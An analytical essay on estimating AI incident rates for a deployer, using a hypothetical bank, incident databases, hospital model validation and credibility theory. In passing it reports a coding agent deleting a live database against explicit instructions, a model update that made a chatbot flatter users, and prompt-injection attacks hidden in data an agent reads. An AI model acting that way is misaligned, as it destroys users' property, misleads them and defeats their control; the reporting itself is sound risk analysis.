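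Many deployers have no better outside source than shared databases. People in banking, insurance and payments told Mengesha and colleagues that their compliance teams relied on news links that coworkers shared informally. These links come from the same press coverage that the databases draw on, and nobody checks them for duplicates or files them where a successor could find them.

A biased database still supports some inferences. One credible case proves that a harm is possible, and the number of recorded cases is a lower bound on the true number, provided the bank first removes duplicates, general stories and unconfirmed allegations. That bound may be far below the true number. AIID's 2025 entries on chatbots and suicide contain six individual cases, compared with an estimated 4 million harmful conversations that year, though most of those conversations probably led to nothing that a journalist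 could have reported.

Even a low bound can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard would cost the invented bank €2,000 a year and reliably prevent fraudsters from taking over a customer's account through the assistant. A takeover would cost the bank €50,000, so the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of one is above 4% a year. In the past year, public databases recorded three confirmed takeovers among 200 comparable banks, or 1.5%. If the databases were complete, the safeguard would cost more than it saved. A 4% rate would mean eight takeovers among those 200 banks, so the safeguard is worth buying if the databases contain fewer than three in eight of the true cases.

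The three cases could also reflect an unlucky year. The long-run average of recorded cases could be as low as 0.62 a year, according to the exact method used to calculate the interval for the bank's own two incidents. At that rate, the safeguard would pay for itself only if the databases contained less than about 8% of cases, which is quite plausible because banks have good reasons to keep such attacks quiet. The bank can therefore make a reasonable decision without knowing the exact share, provided the other banks are comparable.

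The same reasoning can't justify removing a safeguard. If the databases contained no takeovers, the true number could still be eight, because all eight banks might not have reported theirs.

To estimate a rate, the bank has to assume a range for the share of cases that the databases contain. Suppose they contain 12 cases from one year where a bank's assistant gave a wrong answer that cost customers money, and an industry body estimates that banks' assistants handled 600 million conversations that year. The recorded rate is 0.002 per 100,000 conversations. If the databases contain between 0.1% and 5% of all such cases, the actual rate is between 0.04 and 2 per 100,000.

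The upper end of this range is 50 times the lower end, even before allowing for chance variation in the 12 cases. The interval from the bank's own two incidents, 0.06 to 1.8 per 100,000, is a little narrower. The bank can therefore use the public record to check that its rate is not obviously unusual, but the record hardly helps it estimate that rate.

The bank can test what share of its own incidents it detects, but it has no good way to test the public databases' coverage. AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same news sources, so comparing them would understate the share of incidents they both miss. The comparison would also leave out incidents that banks settled privately before any journalist heard of them.

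## Kinds of harm the log has not yet seen

Even an accurate incident rate covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has counted. The hypothetical bank also needs to know how else its assistant could harm a customer, and a public database can help with that even though it misses most incidents.

Suppose a failure happens at the average bank once in 20 years. A complete log of one bank's first year has about a 5% chance of containing it. Across 1,000 banks the failure happens about 50 times a year, so a database that records only one case in 20 has a 92% chance of containing at least one from that year. A bank couldn't use those cases to estimate how often the failure happens, but it would need only one to know what to look for.

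The database can still leave out whole kinds of harm. If only one case in 1,000 of a given kind became public, the database would have a 5% chance of containing one, no better than the bank's own log.

### Estimating how much is missing

A deployer can use its own log to estimate how likely the next incident is to be of a new kind. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised the method while working on German ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). The *Good-Turing estimate* is

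chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all incidents

This is because an incident picked at random from the log has no match among the rest when it is the only one of its kind. The share of such incidents is therefore the chance of picking one with no match, and the next incident should be of a new kind about as often.

The bank's two incidents are too few for this estimate, which would be 100% if they were of different kinds and zero if they were of the same kind. Suppose a much larger bank has logged 40 incidents of 11 kinds. Six kinds occurred once, three occurred twice, and the other two account for the remaining 28 incidents. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%.

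The larger bank can also estimate how many kinds there are in total. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao takes the square of the number of kinds seen once, divides it by twice the number seen twice, and adds the result to the kinds already seen:

11 + 6² / (2 × 3) = 17

If many kinds of harm have occurred once and few have occurred twice, many more are probably missing, because the log has barely begun to sample the rare ones. Chao's formula treats the rare kinds as about equally rare, so its estimate of six is a lower bound. If some are much rarer than others, more than six are missing. If exactly six are missing and they share the 15% equally, the bank should expect to see about four of them in its next 40 incidents.

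Both estimates are rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at worst about 0.62 divided by the number of incidents. For 40 incidents, that means a typical error of up to about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself. Chao's formula is just as unstable. If the bank's next incident repeated one of the kinds seen once, the estimated total number of kinds would fall from 17 to 14. More data helps, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can guarantee a small *proportional* error without assumptions about how common the kinds are, so a bank can't count on telling a 1% chance of something new from a 0.1% chance.

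The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that incidents are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. If one faulty update misled 30 customers about a fee, the log would grow to 70 incidents and the estimate would drop from 15% to 9%, even though the bank had learned nothing about other kinds of failure. The bank can avoid this, as with the incident rate, by counting failures rather than affected customers. But it can't avoid the effect of a new model or tool, which may bring failures that the old system could not have produced. The 17 kinds also include only those that the bank would notice and log.

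The result also depends on how the bank defines a kind of incident. If it files everything under "wrong answer", it will never expect a new kind, and if it records the product, cause and type of customer, nearly every incident will be unique. Published classifications have the same problem. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) sorted one set of risks using two published classifications. The largest category held 44% of the risks in one and over 62% in the other, which had no category for technical failures. A sensible rule for a deployer is to treat two incidents as the same kind if the same safeguard would have prevented both.

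A deployer should not apply these formulas to a public database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) explains that AIID's editors can file an event as a "variant" of an earlier incident with similar causes and harms. Mengesha and colleagues note that AIID also sometimes gives closely related events a single entry. Both practices hide repeats, so too many kinds of harm appear to have happened only once. Journalists' preference for novel events has the same effect.

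### The case for cataloguing failures

The Good-Turing estimate gives the larger bank a reason to think its log is missing some kinds of harm, but doesn't identify them. AIID's founders meant the database to fill that gap. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argues that companies keep making the same mistakes because they have no collective memory of them. The database is supposed to answer the question "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system?" The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* sets the more ambitious goal that each "failure of imagination" should happen only once.

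McGregor gives the example of a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches an incident database for "translate" and finds a case where software translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested him. She learns that nobody can yet rule out such errors, but that the company can reduce the danger by labelling the text as a machine translation. A link to a real case also helps her persuade colleagues who want to launch quickly.

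The officer is hypothetical, and McGregor's main evidence comes from aviation. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and he credits much of the industry's growing safety to its shared database of accidents. But that database contains flight data and expert investigations, whereas AIID contains mostly news reports. McGregor also notes that, unlike AI failures, aviation accidents share a well-defined setting. He doesn't separate the database's effect from that of better aircraft and training.

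Failures do recur. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nude images of female classmates, which spread through messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a frequent pattern and cites a 2024 New York Times report on an "epidemic" of such images in schools.

These repeats support McGregor's premise but not his remedy, because similar cases followed the Spanish one even though it was public. The students who made the images were not trying to avoid harm. A catalogue can prevent a repeat only if somebody who controls the system, such as the app's maker, reads it and wants to act. Sidhu and colleagues argue more generally that collecting incidents does not in itself reduce risk.

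### What other methods miss

Without incident records, a deployer could ask the model's developer what might go wrong, read what researchers have predicted, or run a standard benchmark. Comparisons with actual incidents suggest that each of these misses some kinds of harm.

Developers describe a model's uses and limits in a document called a model card. Rao and colleagues collected about 460,000 of them from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template's default text in place. Rao and colleagues used a language model to classify the risks in the remaining cards and compared these risks with 967 from the research literature and 869 incidents from AIID. The table shows each risk category's share of the total in each source.

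| | Developers' model cards | Research literature | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The rest concerned bias and toxic content or technical failures, which together made up 81% of developers' risks and 51% of incidents.

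The shares in the last column partly reflect what journalists cover, so the 22% doesn't mean that malicious use causes 22% of harm. But AIID contained roughly 130 cases of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which press bias can't explain away. Developers occasionally mentioned misuse, though often too vaguely to help. One video model's card describes the risk as "outputs realistic faces". A bank that took its list of dangers from its developer's model card could easily overlook fraud.

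Researchers write far more about social and economic harm than its share of incidents would suggest. Rao and colleagues think this attention is justified, because such harm builds slowly and is hard to trace to one event. The bank therefore needs the research literature to learn about harms that rarely make the news.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them, the system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything.

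Kumar and colleagues then examined InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases. Every case hides an attacker's instruction in the data that an agent reads, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted. InjecAgent is meant to test only that kind of attack, so this is a gap in coverage rather than a flaw, but it matters to a deployer who treats a good score as a sign of general safety. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, but they state that their records can't supply failure rates.

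Jiao and colleagues classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor, by the one failure most directly involved. They attributed only 196 to the model itself, compared with 779 to how people had deployed or governed the system, 297 to misuse and 59 to the handling of data. In one case, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The model made an ordinary mistake, but it led to serious harm because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

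Coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure (0.67, where 1 is perfect), and Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional. The worst disagreements were between neighbouring types in the same broad group, such as improper and malicious use, so the group totals are probably more reliable than the totals for individual types. Jiao and colleagues didn't run benchmarks on the systems involved. They inferred from the type of failure that a benchmark would have missed it.

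When Jiao and colleagues coded a first batch of incidents, they found cases that didn't fit existing categories, which were designed for adults. They added types such as sexualisation, sexual exploitation and compulsive use. The first two account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Another 14 types of harm to individuals in their codebook have no incidents, but an empty type doesn't always mean that the harm is absent. For example, "Anxiety / distress" is empty, but a separate type, "emotional distress", has 36 cases.

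### Do people act on what they read?

The best experimental evidence concerns people who build AI applications. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that shows people news of related incidents from AIID as they write instructions for a language model. The tool also uses a language model to suggest possible uses, affected people and harms.

Forty-two participants recruited at Google listed the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then examined a different application using either Farsight, a lighter version of it, or a written guide, with 14 people in each group. Finally, they listed the harms that an article summariser might cause, this time without help. On average, the Farsight group named 2.42 more harms than at the start, and the group with the lighter version named 3.00 more. The group with the guide named almost the same number as before (−0.14).

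It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the incidents. In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues asked ten people to rate, on a five-point scale, how helpful various features would be. AI-generated use cases scored 4.1, related incidents 3.3, and the latest incidents 2.4, the lowest of all. Expert raters judged the harms that people named after using the tool to be no more likely or severe than those they named before, but the raters agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict.

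*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) studied AIID on its own in a single university class. The students found incidents they had never heard of, and the exercise may have shifted their thinking towards safety and accountability.

Both studies measured what people came up with or believed soon afterwards. Neither followed a deployed system to see whether anyone added a safeguard or fewer customers were harmed. Individual cases are more encouraging, such as Anthropic's search of its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure in 2026, but good evidence is lacking that consulting a database reduces a deployer's incidents. The invented bank can make a benefit more likely by assigning someone to read new cases and record what the bank decided to do about each.

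### Testing the current system instead

Private logs and public databases both record past incidents, but Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents change too fast for past losses to predict future ones. They say the length of the tasks that agents can complete without help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the agents involved in an incident two years ago could complete tasks only 1/64 as long as today's agents can. They propose that insurers supplement their loss data with tests of each customer's current system, including deliberate attacks, and use the scores when setting prices.

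Tests can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company restricted access at first so that defenders could fix their systems. An incident record could have shown this danger only after someone had misused such a model.

Testing also lets a deployer estimate how often an attack succeeds, because it knows how many attempts it made. Suppose the invented bank tries 500 variations of the account-takeover attack from AIID on its own assistant, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the success rate for such attacks is below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The bank couldn't get that figure for its own model, instructions and filters from any public record. It can also repeat the test after every update.

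The bank still can't calculate how many accounts it will lose, because it doesn't know how many attempts to expect. Real attackers also change their approach until something works, whereas the 500 test messages are fixed.

Some harms are difficult to test for. Jiao and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. In such a relationship, no single message might break a safety rule, so a test that grades replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. A test of the model alone would also miss a school's decision to send armed police without checking first. That kind of failure can continue after the model is replaced, so an old record of it may stay useful longer than records of the model's own errors.

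Testers have to think of a situation before they can test it, and incident records can help them do that. Kumar and colleagues report that their registry already supplies starting points for simulated attacks. They also suggest testing for failures that involve no attacker by varying an agent's workload, its permissions and the way it recovers from errors. Trout and colleagues argue for testing, but they still put shared incident data first among the eight things that AI insurance needs.

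To learn how the current version behaves in a situation that somebody has already described, the bank should therefore trust a recent, realistic test over an old record from either source. But it should still read the records to decide what to test next.

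## How far one deployment resembles another

An incident at another organisation is evidence about a deployer's own system only if the two deployments share the features that caused it. Banks run their assistants on different models, with different instructions and contract databases, for different customers. The hypothetical bank therefore has to decide whose incidents to count as evidence about its own assistant. Philosophers have studied the general form of this question since the nineteenth century.

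### The reference-class problem

A frequency describes a group of cases, called the *reference class*, and every case belongs to many such groups. Suppose an industry body publishes a rate of 1.2 incidents per 100,000 conversations for assistants built on the same model as the invented bank's, and a rate of 0.3 for regional banks' assistants on all models. The bank's assistant belongs to both classes. With 400,000 conversations a year, the bank would expect about five incidents at the first rate and about one at the second. Nobody has published a rate for regional banks that use this particular model, and the two published rates don't determine it, since it could be above 1.2 or below 0.3.

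The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrowness and reliability conflict when a deployer chooses between its own log and a shared record. The bank's log is the narrower class, but two incidents are too few for reliable statistics. The shared record may contain enough incidents, but from a broader class. Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle how much reliability to give up for a closer match. It also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with the model and the sector here. Reichenbach recommended collecting more cases from the overlap in that situation, so the bank could ask the industry body to break its figures down by model and sector together.

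Many philosophers raise this problem against theories that define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main theories, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, either face it too or give no guidance on what to expect. In his view, no class is uniquely right because a probability is always relative to some condition. The bank can therefore accept both published rates without contradiction, since one is conditional on its model and the other on its sector. But Hájek concedes that this does not settle which probability should guide a decision.

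Wesley Salmon, a later philosopher of science, preferred the broadest class that no relevant factor splits into groups with different rates. This is more practical advice for a deployer, because it focuses on which differences affect the failure in question rather than on how alike two organisations look. Two banks' assistants may belong in the same class for one kind of failure and in different classes for another.

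### Which causes carry over

To find the relevant differences, a deployer needs to know what caused the failure. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of AI agents' failures into three groups. System factors come from how the agent was built: its training, its system prompt (the standing instructions) and the code that connects the model to everything else. Contextual factors are the agent's task and the tools and information it works with. Cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input, result from the other two.

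When comparing deployments, it helps to also include the system's users and the people who check its work. The table gives an invented example for each part of a bank's assistant.

| Part | Example of a failure that starts there | Who else should expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It agrees with a customer who has misread her contract | Deployers on the same model version |
| System prompt | An instruction to always give an answer leads to guesses | Deployers with a similar instruction |
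| Surrounding code | A filter misses commands hidden in an email | Deployers using the same filter |
| Tools | The contract lookup rejects requests at busy times | Deployers whose lookup has similar limits |
| Task | A fee depends on an unusual clause | Deployers with similar products |
| Users | Customers leave out a fact that changes the answer | Deployers with similar customers |
| Human checks | Nobody reviews answers about loans | Deployers who also skip the review |

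As a working rule, failures caused by a shared model carry over to every deployment of that model, while those caused by local tools or tasks carry over only to similar set-ups.

Many of an AI agent's failures at a bank may have local causes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a test of 97 simulated customer-service tasks in banking that withholds the bank's policy from the agent, so what the model already knows isn't enough. The paper argues that most real deployments are similar because organisations have internal knowledge that no model was trained on. This argument supports the test's design, but it isn't a measurement of how often missing local knowledge causes failures.

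Most failures also have more than one cause. In the loan-fee case, the lookup service rejected a request, the model made up an answer, and nobody checked it. Suppose the invented bank's log shows 400 failed lookups in 20,000 loan conversations. The assistant made up an answer in 40 of these, and one of those answers cost a customer money. A neighbouring bank has the same model, similar instructions and as many loan conversations, but its lookup service failed only 20 times.

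If the neighbour copied the invented bank's rate, it would expect one such incident a year. It would do better to use only what the two banks share, the model's tendency to guess in 10% of failed lookups. With 20 failed lookups a year, the neighbour would expect two guesses a year and, if one guess in 40 costs money there too, one incident every 20 years. The 10% is also fairly well measured, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%, but the one in 40 is based on a single incident and depends on each bank's fees and customers.

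A deployer can use another deployer's incident in this way only if the record gives the cause, which entries in public databases often omit. When the cause is missing, the deployer can test its own assistant on the reported situation and see whether it fails the same way.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how much one system's performance varies between sites, because many run the same software and can check its predictions against patients' records. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

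Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from outside researchers and found 0.65. In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan, the model scored 0.63 and caught only a third of sepsis cases at the alert threshold tested. Scores at nine hospitals in one network ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the experience of another hospital in the same network could be a poor guide.

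The first version of Epic's sepsis model is now mostly of historical interest, although more than 100 organisations still used it in August 2025. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

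| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 caught. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model did worse at specialist centres, where patients' conditions are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they run a blood count, and the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without one. The slow blood count is a local cause under the working rule, because Michigan would not have learned from another hospital's record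 how many patients it affected.

The second version, however, beat the first on every measure at all four sites. A hospital choosing between the two could therefore rely on other hospitals' comparisons, even though it couldn't copy their alert thresholds or error rates. Likewise, the invented bank might learn from other banks that a new model guesses less often than the old one, but it would need to measure for itself how often each one guesses.

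Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that such variation is to be expected, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, conclude that each hospital should test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly. They suggest first running the model silently, so that staff can compare its output with what happens to patients before anyone acts on it. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible. (Crash rates also vary by place, which is why Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for location.)

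The case for local testing is strong when the outcome is common. The smallest of the four health systems' samples contained 1,345 sepsis cases, while the invented bank has two incidents. The bank can regularly test how often its assistant gives wrong answers, but it can't validate the assistant's rate of serious harm in the same way.

### Language models in several settings

Newer models might vary less between sites, since developers train them on far more varied data. Most studies of one model at several sites still come from medicine, and they find large differences between those sites.

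In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models, which answer in text about images, on X-rays from three institutions. At a US centre with intensive-care patients, one model, CheXagent, missed 8% to 44% of cases, depending on the condition. At a Spanish hospital, it missed every case of five of the six conditions. Another model, MedGemma, never reported disease in its 21,862 judgements there, but most of those judgements were correct because each condition appeared in fewer than 10% of the images.

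Some of this variation comes from the patients and from how each institution labelled its X-rays, and Yu and colleagues can't fully separate these from the models' own behaviour. But the institution alone doesn't explain the results, because a site that was hard for one model wasn't always hard for the other. On the same images and labels, 17 differences in false alarms between institutions were significant for at least one of CheXagent and MedGemma, but only 6 were significant for both.

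Yu and colleagues also tested whether a hospital should judge a model by the hospital's own checks or by other hospitals' records, a choice very close to a deployer's. For each of three institutions, they predicted how often the model would agree with the institution's labels, using between 25 and 200 of its own checked judgements and the full records of the other two. The hardest case was MedGemma at the intensive-care centre, where its accuracy differed by 37 percentage points from its accuracy at the other institutions. With 200 local checks, a rate pooled across all three institutions was off by about 37 points on average, while a method that relied mainly on local counts was off by about 8.

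Across all the settings, that method did no better than one that ignored the other institutions. Its advantage over more elaborate ways of borrowing came mostly from the intensive-care centre, and three institutions are too few to confirm it. The result also concerns errors common enough to show up in 200 checks. The invented bank would almost certainly see no incidents in 200 conversations, so it can't do without outside records as easily.

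Two hospitals can get different results for reasons other than location. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict which emergency patients would return and need admission. The best language model beat conventional methods at one medical centre (AUROC 0.746 against 0.723) but not at the other (0.789 against 0.799). Liu and colleagues attribute this to how informative each centre's records were. But the first centre used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the site from that of the model. Qwen3-8B, the only model run at both centres, scored similarly at each (0.713 and 0.730) and did not beat the best conventional method at either. The second centre's sample also had only 106 returning patients, too few for a precise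 comparison.

Other studies vary one part of the deployment at a time:

- **Wording of the question.** When Yu and colleagues asked a third model, LLaVA-Med, for a written report, it found no disease in any of 60,070 judgements. When they asked about each condition separately, it answered yes every time.
- **Users.** *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites a study in which language models identified medical conditions 95% of the time when given complete information, but only 34% of the time in conversation with human patients.
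- **Language.** In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), six models answered clinical questions competently in English. A leading model also did so in Hausa, a West African language, but the smaller models that poorer health services can afford did not. The study covers only 128 responses.

The invented bank should therefore be cautious about results from another bank if the other bank's customers write in a different language or phrase their questions differently, even when both banks use the same model.

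### Faults that reach many deployers at once

Very different organisations can also get the same fault on the same day if they use the same model. For example, OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users could affect anyone using the new version. For a fault like this, a complaint from someone in another industry is better evidence than a deployer's own log that showed no problems the week before.

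Two deployments that use models from the same developer can still fail differently. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt to direct its answers on a political topic. A business that used the same model with its own system prompt had no reason to expect that failure. A deployer that stays on a fixed version of a model also avoids a faulty update until it switches.

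According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Any large pool is therefore likely to include some deployments with the same faults, but most pairs of deployments may still use different models. If the three developers had equal shares, a customer of one would share its developer with only a little over a quarter of other deployers, and its model version with even fewer. In a pool of fifteen banks, the invented bank might find about four others with its developer. It should look first at those banks' incidents to learn about the model, and at incidents from banks with similar products to learn about the task.

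Trout and colleagues warn that this concentration could expose insurers to claims from many customers at once. They suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers. The same dependence makes a pool less informative than its size implies, because one faulty update can harm customers at several banks. The interval calculated earlier for fifteen banks would therefore be too narrow for faults in a shared model.

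### When the system changes

A deployer's own system also changes over time. After a model update, last year's log describes a system that is no longer in use, even if the customers, tools and staff are the same. When Epic's first sepsis model was set to catch 60% of cases at Wong and colleagues' four sites, between 7% and 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. With the second version, between 13% and 26% did. A hospital that used its old log to plan staffing for the second version could have expected far more false alarms than it got.

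Throwing away the old log would leave the deployer with almost nothing, so it makes sense to count old incidents at a discount. The size of the discount should depend on how much updates usually change the rate. A rate based on y incidents has a relative squared error of about 1/y, from chance alone. If s is the typical change in the natural logarithm of the rate from one version to the next, the update adds s² to that error. The deployer can allow for this by multiplying both the old incidents and the old exposure by

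weight = 1 / (1 + y × s²)

Suppose about two updates in three leave the rate within a factor of two of its old value. Then s is about 0.69, and the old log is worth this much:

| Incidents in the old log | Weight | Equivalent incidents on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 2.1 |

However long the old log is, it counts for at most about two incidents on the new version. If updates typically changed the rate by only 20%, the maximum would be about 30. The formula is rough for very small counts, but it explains why Trout and colleagues expect an insurer's private records of past losses to lose their value quickly. A deployer can estimate s from how much its system's rate of wrong answers changed in past updates, since wrong answers are common enough to compare. This assumes that the rate of harm changes by about as much.

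The invented bank would halve its first year's record from two incidents in 400,000 conversations to one in 200,000, which removes the equivalent of half a year of traffic. Suppose the new version then runs for six months and 200,000 conversations without an incident. The combined estimate is one incident in 400,000 conversations, or 0.25 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.006 to 1.4. If the bank had counted the first year in full, the interval would have been 0.04 to 1.2.

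The bank can keep more of its old evidence by discounting only what the update changed. A new model doesn't affect how often the contract lookup fails, so the old count of 400 failed lookups still counts in full. The bank has to remeasure how often the model guesses when a lookup fails, which it can do by running the 400 stored cases through the new version. If it had replaced the lookup service instead, it would keep the old 10% guess rate and start a new count of failed lookups.

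### Is every deployment unique?

No two deployments are the same, and a deployer might argue that this makes outside records irrelevant. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) reports that the same model sometimes gave different predictions for identical inputs when only the software framework or the GPU configuration changed. If such a change is enough to make two deployments different, every deployment is unique.

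The argument also assumes that these differences matter, and many do. In *FoMoH* (2025), a model trained on health records from Stanford consistently did worse at Columbia University's medical centre than the same kind of model trained on Columbia's own records. One likely reason is that Columbia's records contained about four times as many events per patient each year. But a difference that matters for one question may not matter for another. The four health systems that tested Epic's second model differed in patients, procedures and error rates, yet all found it better than the first. Some differences are also modest. *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (2026) reports accuracy between 78% and 90% across six groups of test sites. A new site with similar patients could reasonably expect accuracy near that range.

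Records from other systems can contain information about a deployer's own. The case for ignoring them usually assumes otherwise without saying so, and this is its weakest premise. Suppose a bank is about to launch its first assistant and has no log. If fifteen other banks have incident rates between 0.2 and 1 per 100,000 conversations, the new bank has good reason to doubt that its own rate will be one in a hundred or one in a billion. How closely it should expect to match them depends on how much rates vary between deployers.

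The argument would also rule out a deployer's own log from before its last update, because the system has changed since then. Sometimes an outside record matches the current system more closely than that log does. At the hospital where Epic's first model scored 0.65, the second version scored at least 0.82, a difference of at least 0.17. The second version's scores at the four sites were all within 0.10 of each other, so any of the other three sites' results with the new model would have been a better guide for that hospital than its own results with the old one.

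## Combining own and shared records in one estimate

Suppose a confidential pool of banks reports a mean rate of 1.5 incidents per 100,000 conversations, three times the invented bank's rate of 0.5. The bank's assistant may be safer than most, or the bank may have had a lucky year. A bank with the average rate would expect six incidents in 400,000 conversations, but about 6% of the time it would have two or fewer, as this bank did.

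The bank can take a weighted average of the two rates, giving its own rate more weight when it has had more conversations and when banks differ more from one another. Actuaries, who calculate insurance premiums, have used this method, called credibility theory, for decades. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) adapts it to banks' losses from errors, fraud and failed systems.

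### Deriving the credibility weight

Let E be the bank's exposure in units of 100,000 conversations, r its own incident rate and m the pool's mean rate. S is the *spread between deployers*, the variance of the true rates across the pool. The bank wants the best value of Z, the *credibility weight*, in

estimate = Z × r + (1 − Z) × m

Each rate can mislead the bank in its own way. The bank's own rate is off by chance. Because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, the variance of this error is about m/E. The pool's mean is off because the bank is not an average bank, and the variance of that error is S. If the two errors are unrelated, the expected squared error of the estimate is

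Z² × m/E + (1 − Z)² × S

Raising Z increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where Z × m/E = (1 − Z) × S, which gives

Z = E / (E + K), where K = m / S

When E equals K, Z is one half, so the two rates get equal weight. At that exposure, the bank's own rate varies by chance about as much as true rates vary between banks.

The derivation uses the pool's mean to estimate the chance error in the bank's own rate. If it used the bank's own rate instead, a year without incidents would appear to have no chance error, and the bank would conclude that its true rate was zero.

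K is an amount of exposure. If y is the number of incidents in the bank's log, the estimate equals (y + K × m) / (E + K). This is the rate the bank would get if it added K units of imaginary conversations to its log, with incidents at the pool's rate. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, reach the same weight by assuming that incidents follow a Poisson distribution and that true rates across banks follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities.

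### The invented bank's estimate

The invented bank has E = 4, r = 0.5 and m = 1.5. The table shows its estimate under three sets of assumptions.

| Spread between deployers | Detection share | K | Weight on own rate | Estimate per 100,000 | Incidents expected in 400,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 3.1 |
| 0.09 | 100% | 16.7 | 0.19 | 1.31 | 5.2 |
| 1.0 | 40% | 1.5 | 0.52 | 1.37 | 5.5 |

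With a spread of 1.0, a typical bank's true rate differs from the mean by about 1.0, the square root of the spread. A true rate of 0.5 would not be unusual, so the bank's own log gets most of the weight.

With a spread of 0.09, a typical bank's rate differs from the mean by only 0.3. A true rate of 0.5 would be more than three times that far from the mean, so the low count is more likely due to luck. The log hasn't changed, but its weight falls from 0.73 to 0.19, and the estimate moves most of the way to the pool's rate.

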